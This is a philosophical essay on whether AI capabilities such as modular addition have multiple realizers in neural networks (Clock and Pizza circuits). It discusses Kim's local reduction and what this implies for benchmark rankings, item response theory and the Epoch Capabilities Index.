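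Philosophers have suggested better ways of counting. For Kim, things belong to one scientific kind in so far as they have similar causal powers, so two realizers are different only if they differ in what they can cause. Reordering a network's neurons doesn't change what it can cause. The Clock and the Pizza differ because the right answer's lead over other answers in the Pizza depends on how far apart the two numbers are, so noise should cause errors on different sums than in the Clock. But two Clock networks with different frequencies also differ a little, for example in which wrong answer comes second. Kim's word "similar" leaves open how much two networks can differ and still count as the same realizer.

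William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that philosophers had compared minds and brains at different levels of detail. If we describe brains as coarsely as we describe pain when we say that both humans and octopuses feel it, their brains have as much in common as their pains (summarised in Cao, 2022, *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*). If we describe the brains in detail, we find differences, but we would also find differences in the pains if we described them in as much detail. Applied to modular addition, this suggests that each capability has one realizer when we describe both at the same level of detail. We could pair "gives the right remainder" with the abstract algorithm of approximate cosets, which Clock and Pizza networks share, and "gives the right remainder with a lead that depends on the difference between the numbers" with the Pizza algorithm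 alone.

This works less well for a memorised table and a rotation circuit. Both give the right remainder, but the only description of their insides coarse enough to cover both seems to be "whatever produces the right remainder", which repeats the role. McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, raise another objection, that Bechtel and Mundale wrongly assume studying brains would tell us nothing about minds if mental states had many realizers. That objection does not affect the advice to compare like with like.

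In a 2016 book on multiple realization, Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro count two things as different realizers of a function only if their differences are relevant to that function. Two corkscrews of different colours don't count as two realizers of removing corks, because colour plays no part in removing them. Nor is it enough that a difference in parts explains a difference in performance. Corkscrews that use different kinds of lever are better candidates. By this test, networks that differ only in the order of their neurons don't count as different realizers. The Clock and the Pizza, as Zhong and colleagues described them, would count as two, since multiplying and taking absolute values are different ways of getting the answer. The remaining disagreement is about what the networks do, and there may be only one realizer if Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right that networks trained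 in the usual way all do much the same thing.

Cao argues that the more a role requires, the fewer things can fill it. Philosophers' examples of multiple realization tend to have a single, simple function. Brain cells do many things at once, and their signalling is closely tied to their metabolism, so a replacement would have to do far more than pass on electrical pulses. Cao is more open to multiple realization for very specific capacities under restricted conditions, and adding modulo 59 fits that description. If we also required the right answer's lead over the other answers to be the same for every pair of numbers, we would exclude the Pizza algorithm. Limiting the network's size would exclude a table of ten-digit sums. Broad abilities such as translation may therefore have fewer possible realizers than the tasks on which researchers have found several.

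### The case for "only local"

Applied to networks, Kim's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. We define a capability by a causal role, and a network has the capability by having something that fills the role.
2. Networks that share a capability have different realizers.
3. To reduce a capability is to identify it with its realizer.
4. Different realizers do not together form a single kind.
5. Therefore, a capability can be reduced only among networks that share a realizer.

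The first premise is a choice of definition, and the input–output definition of adding fits it. The second combines two claims that the Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes: that a property *could* have different realizers, and that it *does* have them in actual systems. For tasks with finitely many inputs, the "could" claim is easy to establish, because a large enough table could always replace a circuit. So no single reduction of this kind will cover every possible network that adds modulo 113. But interpretability researchers mostly want to know about the networks that training actually produces. Some writers on AI safety describe neural computations in general as multiply realizable, but the evidence varies by task. It is good for memorising and rotating within a single network's training, disputed for the Clock and the Pizza, and mostly indirect for language models.

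Someone who thinks a capability is the property of having *some* circuit that fills the role will reject the third premise. On that view, one reduction covers every network with the capability, though it doesn't explain how any of them works. Researchers would still need a separate explanation for each kind of circuit, so the number of explanations would be the same on either view.

Kim supports the fourth premise by arguing that evidence about one realizer does not carry over to another. If we accept the premise, the conclusion follows, but a local reduction can still cover more than one network. The Llama models suggest that a reduction can cover a model and some of its descendants, and the Pythia models suggest that it can cover a range of sizes. A reduction may also cover only one kind of input to a single model. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*,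 a circuit found on one version of a task was faithful to the other versions in fewer than half of the pairs tested.

### Individual differences

Kim considered the objection that the members of a species differ too much for even a local reduction to work. People's brains develop differently, and an injury can change how one person's brain does something. The philosopher Terence Horgan later suggested that one person might have radically different realizers of the same mental state at a single moment. Ned Block had complained in 1978 that if we narrow mental kinds until each has one realizer, psychology will lose most of its generalisations.

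Kim had two replies. First, neuroscientists look for mechanisms that most normal humans share, and would hardly do so without good reason to think such mechanisms exist. Second, reduction would still be possible in principle even if every person's brain worked differently. Each person would still belong to some structure type, perhaps with no other members, and their psychology would reduce to their own neurobiology. Research into such types might not be worth the trouble, but Kim thought that was a practical matter.

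For networks, the first reply depends on the kind of evidence Prakash and colleagues collected, and it holds better for fine-tuned models than across model families. The second reply always succeeds because a network's complete set of weights always counts as a realizer, but for the same reason it does not show that anyone will find an informative reduction.

An account that covers only one network might be called an explanation of a single case. Fodor called such local accounts explanations rather than reductions. Kim thought Fodor was too preoccupied with Nagel's model of reduction, and that explaining a theory's laws for one type of structure was as good an example of reduction as any.

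Kim seems right about states such as carries. An account of how one network holds a carry applies to a great many sums and predicts what would happen if someone changed the activations, so it supports laws, though only for one set of weights. The network's ability to add is a single fact about those weights, so an account of it looks more like an explanation of one case. But if the account identifies which features of the network matter, it covers any network that has them, whether or not anyone has trained one. A list of all the weights doesn't identify those features.

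An account of one network can also help explain others that work differently. McGrath and Russin compare a scientist who studies the mind to someone working out the rules of chess by watching people play. The rules don't depend on the shape of a pawn, and people could play with coconuts instead. But if all the pieces in the front row look alike, that is a good clue that they move alike. Similarly, the idea of approximate cosets came from studying particular networks, then helped explain others with different moduli and architectures.

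### A circuit that no longer drives the answers

All this assumes that a realizer fills its role in the network that has it. Lewis denied this for pain. In a 1980 essay, he imagined a Martian who reacts to injury as we do but has a quite different internal state. He also imagined a madman who has the same internal state as other people in pain, but it makes him think about mathematics and snap his fingers, and he has no wish to stop it. To count both as being in pain, Lewis proposed that someone is in pain if they are in the state that fills the role of pain in the appropriate population. Ideally, they belong to this population and are not exceptional in it, and it is a natural kind such as a species. It also helps if the population is ours, since "pain" is our word.

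The madman is in pain because his state is the one that fills the role of pain in other humans. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, corrected an earlier essay on the same grounds. In that essay, he had asked how to work out a person's beliefs and desires from the physical facts about that person alone. He now thought this would be the right question only about a unique being, not a human.

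We can imagine a network like Lewis's madman. Suppose someone takes the network Nanda and colleagues studied and trains it further to name the larger of two numbers, and that the rotation circuit survives intact but new weights have a larger effect on the scores than it does. Given 100 and 50, the network now answers 100, although its neurons still hold the cosine and sine of the angle for 37, the sum modulo 113. The evidence on fine-tuning makes such a network easier to believe in than the madman.

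On the input–output definition, this network cannot add. It is less clear whether it has worked out the sum. On Kim's definition it has not, because its activations do not cause the right answer. On Lewis's account it has, provided that the same activations do cause the right answer in most networks in the appropriate population.

But networks do not come in species. The invented network is unusual among the original's descendants but normal among its own copies. If somebody deleted every other descendant and made a million copies of this one, it would become normal in both populations. It might then no longer count as holding the sum, even though nothing inside it had changed. Critics have made the same objection to Lewis's account of pain, on which his madman could apparently end his pain by killing everyone else. One could reply that the population includes its past members, but we would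 still have to decide how far back to go.

*Of mice and madmen*, a draft paper, argues that relying on populations creates a more general problem. One individual barely affects the statistics of a large population, so an interpretation that fits the population can attribute almost anything to that individual and still fit as well as any other. The paper concludes that Lewis's account would let us interpret anyone as having any consistent set of mental states.

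For networks, we can often avoid appealing to populations. A researcher could remove the new weights from the invented network and see whether it gives correct sums again. If it does, that network's rotation circuit can still add when nothing overrides it. Other networks may help us find the circuit, but they don't determine what it does.

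## Whether a capability with many realizers is one property

Suppose we train two networks to add modulo 59, and both get all 3,481 pairs right. One is a Clock, which adds angles, and the other is a Pizza, which finds the midpoint between two points on a circle. Researchers disagree about whether ordinary training produces two such different kinds of network, but let us assume it does and that we have explained how each one works. We then know what adding is in each network. It is less clear whether the ability to add modulo 59, which both networks seem to have, is one property.

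### Kim's three options

In *Making Sense of Emergence*, Kim describes three views one could take of a property with several realizers. For our two networks, they are:

- The ability to add is a higher-level property that both networks share. It differs from both circuits, and we cannot reduce it to them.
- The ability to add is a disjunction, the property of having the Clock circuit or the Pizza circuit or any other circuit that fills the role.
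- There is no such property. We only have the concept of being able to add, which picks out one property in the Clock network and another in the Pizza network.

Many functionalists take mental states to be irreducible higher-level properties. Kim argued in 1992 that this view is unstable, because having some property that fills a role is just having one of the properties that fill it. If only two circuits could add, having some circuit that adds would be the same property as having one of those two. Someone who accepts the higher-level property therefore cannot consistently reject the disjunction of its realizers as too mixed to be a proper property.

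Every triangle with three equal sides has three equal angles, and vice versa, yet many philosophers would say that having equal sides and having equal angles are two properties. So Kim needs a further reason to think that the higher-level property is no better than the disjunction.

The disjunction is at least more definite for networks than for pain. *TinyAdder*, the hand-made network that adds ten-digit numbers, has 36 parameters. If a computer stores each in 32 bits, there are about 10³⁴⁷ ways to set them, and in that architecture the ability to add would be the property of having one of the settings that work. Kim's identity for pain would depend on the laws of nature, but once we fix the formulas that a network's layers compute, arithmetic alone determines which settings give correct sums. A list of the working settings would explain nothing, though, because we would have to test every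 setting to compile it. It would also cover only one architecture, and people could invent any number of others.

### Jade

Kim's best-known argument against the higher-level property uses the example of jade, which turned out to be two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different molecular structures. Suppose we had seen millions of green samples of jade, and all of them were jadeite. They would be very good evidence that jadeite is green but no evidence about nephrite. Kim concluded that "Jade is green" looks like one law but is two laws joined together. He also concluded that jade is not projectible, which means that the samples we have seen do not support predictions about the next one.

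Block (1996), in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, gives a medical version of the reasoning. In the example, there are 50,000 recorded cases of ibuprofen helping someone with arthritis. Each of these patients also counts as having "arthritis or lupus". If the records confirmed that ibuprofen helps everyone with arthritis or lupus, they would also confirm that it helps people with lupus, even though none of the patients had lupus.

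Suppose we initially give "jadeite is green" and "nephrite is green" a probability of 1/2 each and treat them as independent. The probability that all jade is green is then 1/4. Observing enough green jadeite would raise it to nearly 1/2, so in one sense the samples do support the generalisation about jade. But the probability that nephrite is green stays at 1/2, and that is the probability we need to predict the colour of a piece of nephrite.

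Kim objected only to some disjunctions. Any emerald is either African or non-African, but this does not make "emeralds are green" two laws. We believe that emeralds from different places are alike in the ways that determine their colour, but we do not believe this about jadeite and nephrite.

He then applied the argument to pain. Putnam and Fodor had said that the disjunction of pain's realizers was too mixed to be a scientific kind. But if physicalists are right, creatures are in pain exactly when they have one of these realizers, so Kim asked why pain should be any more of a scientific kind than the disjunction. For example, if sharp pains at random intervals make humans anxious, that is because of how human brains work, so we have no reason to expect the same of Martians whose brains work quite differently. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Kim had reversed the argument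 from multiple realization. Putnam and Fodor had used it to protect psychology from reduction, while Kim used it to argue that psychology has no single subject matter.

Something like the jade case could easily have happened with addition. If Zhong and colleagues had cut only Clocks down to a single circle, they might have concluded that the difference between the two numbers does not affect the accuracy of any network that adds modulo 59, but it does affect the accuracy of their Pizza.

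The argument has less force when we choose the samples at random. If half of all jade were nephrite, 20 random samples would all be jadeite only about once in a million tries. Similarly, we can estimate from a network's score on random sums roughly how it will do on the rest of the range, whatever is going on inside it. But researchers do not choose networks at random from all those that can add. Someone who projected from the networks with nearly circular embeddings, which Zhong and colleagues mostly analysed, to all the others would have been like the collector who had only jadeite.

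### Do instances of adding have the same causal powers?

Kim had another argument, which relies on what things cause and not on what we can infer about them. Put in terms of addition, it runs as follows:

1. Things belong to one scientific kind in so far as they have similar causal powers.
2. When a network can add because it has a certain circuit, its ability to add has the same causal powers as that circuit. This is the causal inheritance principle.
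3. Different realizers have different causal powers.
4. Therefore the ability to add has different causal powers in different networks, and splits into as many kinds as it has realizers.

Kim thought the two arguments were connected, because causal powers involve laws and laws are regularities that we can project. He admitted that he had not worked out this connection in detail.

Kim argued that denying the causal inheritance principle means accepting that new causal powers "magically emerge" at the higher level, with nothing at the lower level to account for them. But one can also deny it by holding that a higher-level property has only some of its realizer's causal powers, which introduces no new ones.

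Both of our networks' circuits give the right answer the highest score, but they differ in how far that score exceeds the others. If a network used the frequencies 17, 3 and 44 equally, then by my arithmetic the right answer would score about 1.06 above the next highest in a Clock, whatever the two numbers were. In a Pizza, the margin would be the same if the two numbers were equal, but only about 0.07 if they differed by 26, so a little noise could make the network answer wrongly. If the ability to add has only the powers that define it, the two networks share it completely, but if it has all the powers of the circuit, as Kim claimed, it is not the same ability in both.

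Kim would probably reply that we count realizers as distinct only when they differ significantly in what they cause, so a property with several realizers must be causally mixed. But realizers can differ significantly in one respect and be alike in another. The Clock and the Pizza react differently to noise, which disqualifies "can add modulo 59" from laws about noise but doesn't rule it out of other laws.

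### Laws that hold across realizers

Fodor thought that sciences like psychology and economics plainly had such laws. He replied to Kim in 1997 in *Special Sciences: Still Autonomous After All These Years*. According to Block, part of his reply was that jade is a bad model for pain. Only jadeite and nephrite could ever be jade, but the list of pain's realizers is open, because creatures with silicon brains could feel pain even if none exist now.

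Block doubts that this helps Fodor. If we found an unknown stone with all the superficial properties of jade, we might well call it a third kind of jade. And an open list should be harder to project from than a closed one, because we know even less about the cases still to come. He seems right about this, since the list of ways to add modulo 59 is open too, and we can infer little from the Clock and the Pizza about a method nobody has thought of yet.

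The more important question is whether any laws hold across different realizers. Bad examples are easy to find. Any network that can add modulo 59 gives the same answer to 3 + 4 and 4 + 3, but this follows from the definition of addition, so no one needs to observe any networks to know it. Block notices a similar flaw in two popular examples of higher-level explanation, a computer that makes an error because of its program and a square hole that will not admit a round peg. Both explanations rely heavily on mathematics.

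*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* provides a better example. It reports that the number of frequencies grows roughly with the logarithm of the modulus in both Clocks and Pizzas. This is a discovery, because nothing in the definition of adding mentions frequencies, and someone who had found it in Clocks would have been right to expect it in Pizzas. But the regularity concerns networks that learned to add through a certain kind of training. It doesn't cover everything that can add, since a memorised table of all 3,481 answers can add without using frequencies.

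Franklin (2022), in *Explaining the Autonomy of the Special Sciences*, reports that Fodor found the independence of the higher-level sciences mysterious and thought it could not be explained. Loewer (2009) took the title of *Why is there anything except physics?* from a question Fodor asked himself. Loewer thinks Fodor wavered between treating this independence as a fact about the world and treating it as a fact about us, namely that we could never follow the physics closely enough to do without economics.

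Franklin argues that such independence is real but that lower-level facts can explain it. His example is the nerve signal, which does not depend on how each ion moves across the cell membrane. The network Nanda and colleagues studied is a small parallel, since it worked about as well when they replaced most of its neurons' activations with simple formulas. We know from the trigonometry which aspects of the activations matter, so we can describe what this network does without tracking every neuron and explain why that is safe. But this kind of explanation covers one network at a time, so to project from the Clock to the Pizza, we need a reason to think they are alike.

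### Training as a source of similarity

Block offers such a reason. In Disney films teacups can think and talk, but in the real world a thing needs much more structure than a teacup has to do either. According to what he calls the Disney Principle, the laws of nature limit how one can make something that fits a given description. There may be several ways to make a thinker, but they will have some things in common because so many other ways are impossible.

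Block also says that natural selection, learning and deliberate design make things alike. Children who learn fractions from different teachers end up understanding much the same thing, and pens of very different construction are alike in that they do not dissolve in ink. He thinks these processes alone produce only superficial similarities. Selection favours any eye that works, whatever its mechanism. But it can act only on eyes that can be built, and any eye must have some part that lets light through without losing too much information. Unrelated eyes therefore resemble one another in their materials as well as in their function.

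For networks, the training objective and the data play the role of selection, and the architecture and the mathematics of the task supply the constraints. Training differs from Block's picture of selection because it can affect the mechanism as well as the answers. The part of the objective that rewards correct answers does not depend on how the network gets them, but weight decay does.

We can add this to the earlier calculation. Suppose there is a probability *s* that, because of what Clocks and Pizzas have in common, a generalisation holds in both or in neither, and that otherwise the two cases are independent. If the generalisation starts with a probability of 1/2 in each case, then once we are sure it holds in Clocks, the probability that it holds in Pizzas is (1 + *s*)/2. If *s* is 0, the probability stays at 1/2, as with jade. If *s* is 0.6, it rises to 0.8. For emeralds from two continents,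 *s* is close to 1.

The value of *s* depends on the generalisation. Block's example is the pain that American air force dentists noticed in pilots during the Second World War. In unpressurised planes, the pilots' sinuses expanded and brought back the pain of old dental work. This is probably an accident of how human nerves are arranged, so we should not expect it in a creature whose pains have a different realizer. By contrast, the psychologist Roger Shepard found a pattern that holds in pigeons looking at colours and in people listening to Morse code. The chance that an animal will treat a new stimulus like a familiar one falls off roughly exponentially with the psychological distance between them. Shepard also showed that a good engineer would build this pattern into a creature, given a few simple assumptions about its needs and environment, so we can expect it in creatures we have never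 encountered.

Addition has examples of both sorts. GPT-J's tendency to give answers exactly 10 too small or too large looks like the pilots' toothache. We should expect it in another model only if that model also represents numbers in a way that gives answers 10 apart similar scores. The logarithmic growth in the number of frequencies is closer to Shepard's law, since the proof of how many frequencies are enough applies to any network that uses such waves.

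Block concluded that being a kind is a matter of degree and depends on the property we want to predict. On this view, "can add modulo 59" is a fairly good kind for predicting how many frequencies a trained network uses and a poor one for predicting how noise will affect it. He accepted that no one knew how strong the constraints on thinking creatures are. For small networks, we can find out by training a few hundred and counting.

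I find this the most convincing reply to the jade argument, but Block himself points out a limitation. People design pens to have many properties in common, so we can make predictions about the next pen, but it does not follow that being a pen causes anything. Similarly, training may lead a network both to produce correct sums and to use a small number of frequencies, without the ability to add causing either. Block therefore suggests distinguishing between kinds that we can project and kinds that have causal powers. If he is right, his reply answers the jade argument but not Kim's causal argument.

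### If only the concept is left

If Kim is right, there is no general property of being able to add. Derk Pereboom and Hilary Kornblith objected, in a passage Kim quotes, that separate reductions for each species leave the pains of different species with nothing in common, and that this amounts to denying that pain exists. Block had made a similar point in 1980 when he asked what the pains of dogs and people have in common that makes them pains.

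Kim answered that they have the role in common. He conceded that they may share nothing intrinsic, but argued that functionalists cannot object to this, because they define pain by its role so that creatures with different insides can have it. He also distinguished his view from the kind of eliminativism that treats pain as no more real than witches. He compared pain instead to jade, tables and adding machines. There are no laws about tables as such, but no one concludes from this that tables don't exist.

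The case for a single property is stronger for adding networks than for pain. The Clock and the Pizza give the same result for every pair of numbers. This is an exact mathematical fact about them, and we did not create it by grouping them under one word. It is also intrinsic in one respect, because any copy of the weights in the same architecture computes the same thing. So the networks have something in common, and Kim's argument gives us no reason not to call it a property. He did deny that it would be of any use to science. In 1999 he said that one could insist on it as a genuine property, but that "the victory would be empty".

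Whether it is empty to say that two networks share a capability depends on what we want the shared property to explain. According to Block, Fodor noted that the old advertising question "What makes Wheaties the breakfast of champions?" has two kinds of answer. One is that lots of champions eat them. The other is about vitamins, and a nutritionist would have to supply it. Kim's account can give only the first kind of answer to what makes two networks able to add: they both give correct sums over some range. The word "capability" then summarizes what a network does but doesn't explain why it does it, just as calling a pill a sleeping pill doesn't explain why it sends people to sleep.

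### Narrower abilities that match the circuits

Esfeld, Sachse and Soom, in *Marrying the merits of Nagelian reduction and functional reduction*, think that Kim gave up too much. Classical genetics makes many successful predictions, and it would be odd if its concepts corresponded to nothing in nature. They blame the way Kim divides up a property. "Pain in humans" and "pain in octopuses" combine a psychological concept with biological groups. Psychology gives no reason to divide pain this way, and once we have divided it, we can't recombine the parts into one property.

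They propose to divide the role itself. They argue that if two realizers bring about the same effects by different mechanisms, the effects will differ in some circumstances. Two DNA sequences that usually give a flower the same colour may have different side effects in the cell, and in an unusual environment that difference may affect how well the plant survives. Geneticists can therefore define two narrower kinds of gene by how each contributes to survival across a range of environments, without mentioning DNA. Each narrower kind will correspond to one kind of molecule, so bridge laws will hold in both directions. Geneticists can then recover the original kind by leaving out the extra detail.

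The proposal fits the two adding networks quite well. The general ability is giving the right answer to every pair. We can define two narrower abilities by what happens when someone adds noise to the scores:

| | Without noise | With some noise |
|---|---|---|
| Even adding | All sums right | Errors equally common at every difference between the numbers |
| Uneven adding | All sums right | Errors concentrated at certain differences |

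These definitions use only sums, errors and noise. We can derive from the Clock's formula that it has even adding, and from the Pizza's formula that it has uneven adding. If we then ignore the noise, we can derive that both can add. "Capability" becomes a general term that covers more precise ones, much as "can swim" covers both people who could swim in rough water and people who could not.

It is hard to make the match exact. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that networks with a torus in their first layer, like Clocks, give the right answer a score that depends little on the difference between the numbers being added. Even adding may therefore have at least two realizers. Esfeld and colleagues would reply that the realizers must behave differently in some other circumstance. That is surely true if experimenters may change individual activations, but someone who knew only about sums could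 not use or understand a definition that relied on such changes.

Their proposal also doesn't answer the jade argument, so far as I can see. It shows how to derive a law about adding from laws about its narrower kinds, which is possible only if the law holds in each of them. To find out whether it does, we still have to examine both kinds, since we could not learn what uneven adders do from a thousand tests of even ones. Esfeld and colleagues do explain that the general kind might be worth having because the differences between realizers don't affect selection in many environments. Differences in how the networks respond to noise likewise don't affect ordinary training and testing, as long as no one adds noise.

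### Clusters of properties

Pober (2022), in *Reduce Them All*, objects that Kim's answer to Pereboom and Kornblith explains too little. If all that pains share is that they fall under the concept of pain, we can still ask what makes them fall under it. Kim can answer that they all play the same role. But by 2008, in a passage Pober quotes, Kim was saying that psychological kinds have only nominal essences, meaning that members of a kind have nothing in common except that they meet the conditions for using the word. Pober wants to show that a broad kind such as pain and a narrow one such as human pain can both be natural kinds.

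Pober relies here on a theory of natural kinds that the philosopher Richard Boyd developed for biology. Members of a species tend to share a cluster of properties because of processes such as interbreeding and common descent. No single property has to be present in every member, so a tiger without stripes is still a tiger. Clusters can also sit inside larger clusters, so a species and its family may both be natural kinds. Pober gives the example of two watches with the same arrangement of gears, one with brass gears and the other with aluminium ones. Brass and aluminium are different substances, but both are metals, and metals are also a natural kind, so he thinks the watches do not have different realizers in any interesting sense.

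Two Clock networks that use different frequencies are like these watches. The Clock and the Pizza differ more than that, but they may belong to a larger cluster. Both kinds of network use only a few frequencies, most of their neurons each follow a wave of a single frequency, and they get sums right that were not in their training data. These properties go together because of the task and the way the networks learn, which is the sort of explanation Boyd's theory requires. If that is correct, "trained network that adds modulo 59" is a natural kind that includes Clocks and Pizzas as narrower kinds and allows exceptions, such as the network in which one neuron does not follow a wave.

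Pober also suggests identifying a display with the core part that different devices have in common and ignoring the rest of the machinery. Liquid-crystal screens and old cathode-ray televisions, for example, are built very differently, but both have a part that lights up pixels. This suggestion works less well for the Clock and the Pizza. Both place the numbers on circles and read off the answer from waves, but they differ in the step that combines the two numbers, which is the one we would most like to call adding.

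Treating the ability to add as a cluster of properties has a more basic problem. A complete table of answers can add by the input–output definition, but it has almost none of the other properties in the cluster. It seems better to keep that definition and treat the cluster as a kind of mechanism that many networks with the ability happen to have. We can then generalize from one trained network to another when both have that kind of mechanism, but we need some evidence that they do beyond their correct sums.

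## What local reduction means for comparing models

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, and people use benchmarks to rank models without knowing how the models work. If models A and B realize a capability differently, we have to explain them separately, and it is no longer obvious what a ranking of the two compares. The answer depends on the claim that someone bases on the scores. People make at least four such claims, and each needs A and B to have something different in common:

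| Claim | What A and B must have in common |
|---|---|
| A solved more of these items than B. | The causal role that defines the capability |
| A has more of the capability than B. | A scale, and items that relate to it in the same way for both models |
| A copes with inputs outside the test, so B, which has the same score, will cope with them too. | Enough similarity to project from one realizer to the other |
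| This circuit measures the capability in A, so we can use it to measure B. | The realizer |

### Counting correct answers

To compare how many answers two models get right, we need only an input–output definition that applies to both, with the same items, the same scoring and a clear boundary around each system. We could compare a Clock network with a complete table of sums, or either with a person. Kim's argument doesn't rule out such comparisons, because he agreed that different realizers can fill the same role. The boundary is a bigger problem in practice, since one model can get very different scores with two harnesses, as GPT-6 Astra did on ARC-AGI-3.

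If the items are a random sample from a stated range, the comparison extends to the whole range. Suppose A solves 800 of 1,000 random items and B solves 700. The gap of ten percentage points is about five times its standard error, so A would almost certainly solve more of the whole range than B, regardless of how the two models work.

*Position* (2025), a paper that argues against evaluating AI with human tests, accepts that rankings of this kind are useful but objects to treating a score as a measurement of some underlying quantity. Fine-tuning a model on legal questions might raise its score on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions from many subjects, but the paper argues that it would be absurd to say this raises the model's general intelligence.

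### When the mix of items decides

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that users care whether a system can do mathematics, rather than how it does on a particular mathematics benchmark, because mathematical ability determines whether it can file their taxes or teach their children. Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, cites a review of 445 benchmarks in which only 53.4% came with any evidence of construct validity.

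Suppose a test contains two types of item. A solves 90% of the first type and 50% of the second, while B solves 60% and 80%. Their total scores depend on the mix:

| Ratio of first type to second | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3:1 | 80% | 65% |
| 1:3 | 60% | 75% |

If the first type makes up a share *w* of the test, A leads by 60*w* − 30 percentage points. Every row is a correct count for some test. But "A has more of the capability" is supposed to be a claim about the models, and here its truth depends on the mix of questions someone chose. We could settle this by defining the capability over a stated distribution of questions, but someone with a different use in mind could reasonably choose another distribution and get the opposite ranking.

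Differences in mechanism can produce such profiles. Take two Pizza networks that add modulo 59, and cut each down to a single circle, with frequency 1 in one network and frequency 2 in the other. The right answer's lead over its nearest rival is proportional to the midpoint's distance from the centre, which depends on the difference between the two numbers:

| Difference | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 |
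|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| 29 | 0.03 | 1.00 |

If we add some noise to the scores, the network with frequency 1 will do much better than the network with frequency 2 on pairs that differ by 15, and much worse on pairs that differ by 29. Which network does better overall depends on how many pairs of each kind the test contains. Both use the same procedure, so one local reduction can cover two networks with opposite performance profiles. Profiles may also differ because one model saw more examples of one type in training, so a difference in profile does not establish a difference in mechanism.

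### A scale for models and items

Psychometrics, the branch of psychology that deals with mental tests, has a standard way of handling test-takers who differ in ability and items that differ in difficulty. Item response theory places both on one scale. It is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research institute Epoch AI publishes. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

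1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* the benchmark's difficulty, and α a positive number called the slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. For example, WeirdML, which consists of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, an older set of puzzles from ARC Prize, have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4. The expected score of a model at 140 is 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. At 150, the figures are 59% and 72%, because ARC-AGI has the steeper slope.

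Since every slope is positive, the model with the higher capability should do better on every benchmark, but in the example A does better on the first item type and B on the second. If both item types have the same slope, A's odds of a right answer divided by B's should be the same for each type. On the first type, A's odds are 9 to 1 and B's are 1.5 to 1, a ratio of 6. On the second, they are 1 to 1 and 4 to 1, a ratio of 1/4. With equal numbers of each type, the best fit gives both models the same capability and predicts that each will score 75% on the first type and 65% on the second. All four predictions are wrong by 15 points.

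Measurement invariance fails here. It requires that models with the same capability have the same chance of solving an item, whichever group they belong to. Psychometricians test for violations by adding to the formula a term for each combination of item and group. If the term is clearly different from zero, the item favours one group at equal ability. They call this differential item functioning.

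The test is difficult to apply because it first has to match the groups on ability, which requires some items that we trust. If the first type of item is the proper measure of the capability, the second is biased against A, but if the second is the proper measure, the first is biased against B. Neither may be biased, and the two types may measure different capabilities. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) faces this problem when comparing the same benchmark in several languages. The classical test requires groups of equal ability, but the language of a question affects how well models perform overall.

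Measurement invariance does not require a shared realizer. Temperature has different realizers in a gas and in a solid, but if both are at 20°C, no heat flows between them when they touch. This relation holds across the realizers, so it can support a common scale. Similarly, two chess programs that work quite differently can play each other, and Elo ratings turn the results into a scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a forum post, grants that such ratings are meaningful as chances of winning, but adds that they do not translate into anything except beating others. For most capabilities, the systems being compared do not interact directly in this way. The scale then has to come from the pattern of right and wrong answers, so it matters whether that pattern is the same in different models.

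### Do model families differ?

Zheng and Yang examined this for five families of language models: Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026), they used the item-by-item answers of thousands of models on five benchmarks and proceeded as follows:

1. They estimated each model's abilities from its answers, without using the family labels. They allowed for many kinds of ability, up to 128 on some benchmarks.
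2. For each item, they estimated how much better or worse each family did than those abilities predicted.
3. They kept the half of the items on which the families differed least, and weighted them to preserve the benchmark's mix of subjects and difficulty.
4. They rescored a separate set of models, uploaded by different people, on these items alone.

Dropping any half of a benchmark will change some rankings by chance, so they also rescored the models on 1,000 random selections of the same length and mix.

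The overall rankings changed little, with 2.5% to 4.2% of all pairs from different families swapping places. Swaps were more common among near ties, which Zheng and Yang defined as pairs from different families that the full benchmark separated by at most one percentage point. The table gives the share of these pairs that swapped places.

| Benchmark | Items on which families differ least | Random items (median) |
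|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% |

At 50%, the original order would predict the new one no better than chance. So on MMLU-Pro, a lead of less than a point over a model from another family is almost no evidence of which model would lead on the selected items. WinoGrande is no more sensitive to this selection than to a random one, though its near ties are not very stable under either.

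Part of the effect was not specific to families. On the four affected benchmarks, nearly tied models from the same family also swapped places about 10 points more often than under random selection. For nearly tied models from different families, this excess was 7 to 18 points larger. No family gained consistently from the change. Two language models labelled the items without access to the families' results, and their labels showed no reliable difference in content.

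These results don't show how the models work. Zheng and Yang inferred the families from models' names, which lump together architecture, training data and the uploaders' habits. The size of the effect also depended on how they estimated ability, and with another method the excess on the four benchmarks fell to between 7.5 and 23.1 points. The selected items aren't a better test either, because a family may do well on an item through a real strength that the estimate missed. But the study does give a rough idea of when the choice of items matters, since large differences between models usually remain when the items change, while differences of less than a point often don't.

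### One number for every model

The ECI is designed for large differences, including differences between models released years apart. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale of general capability. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and in September 2026 it scored GPT-6 Astra at 167. Under the formula, a rise from 150 to 167 should raise the expected score from 59% to about 85% on WeirdML, and from 72% to about 99% on ARC-AGI.

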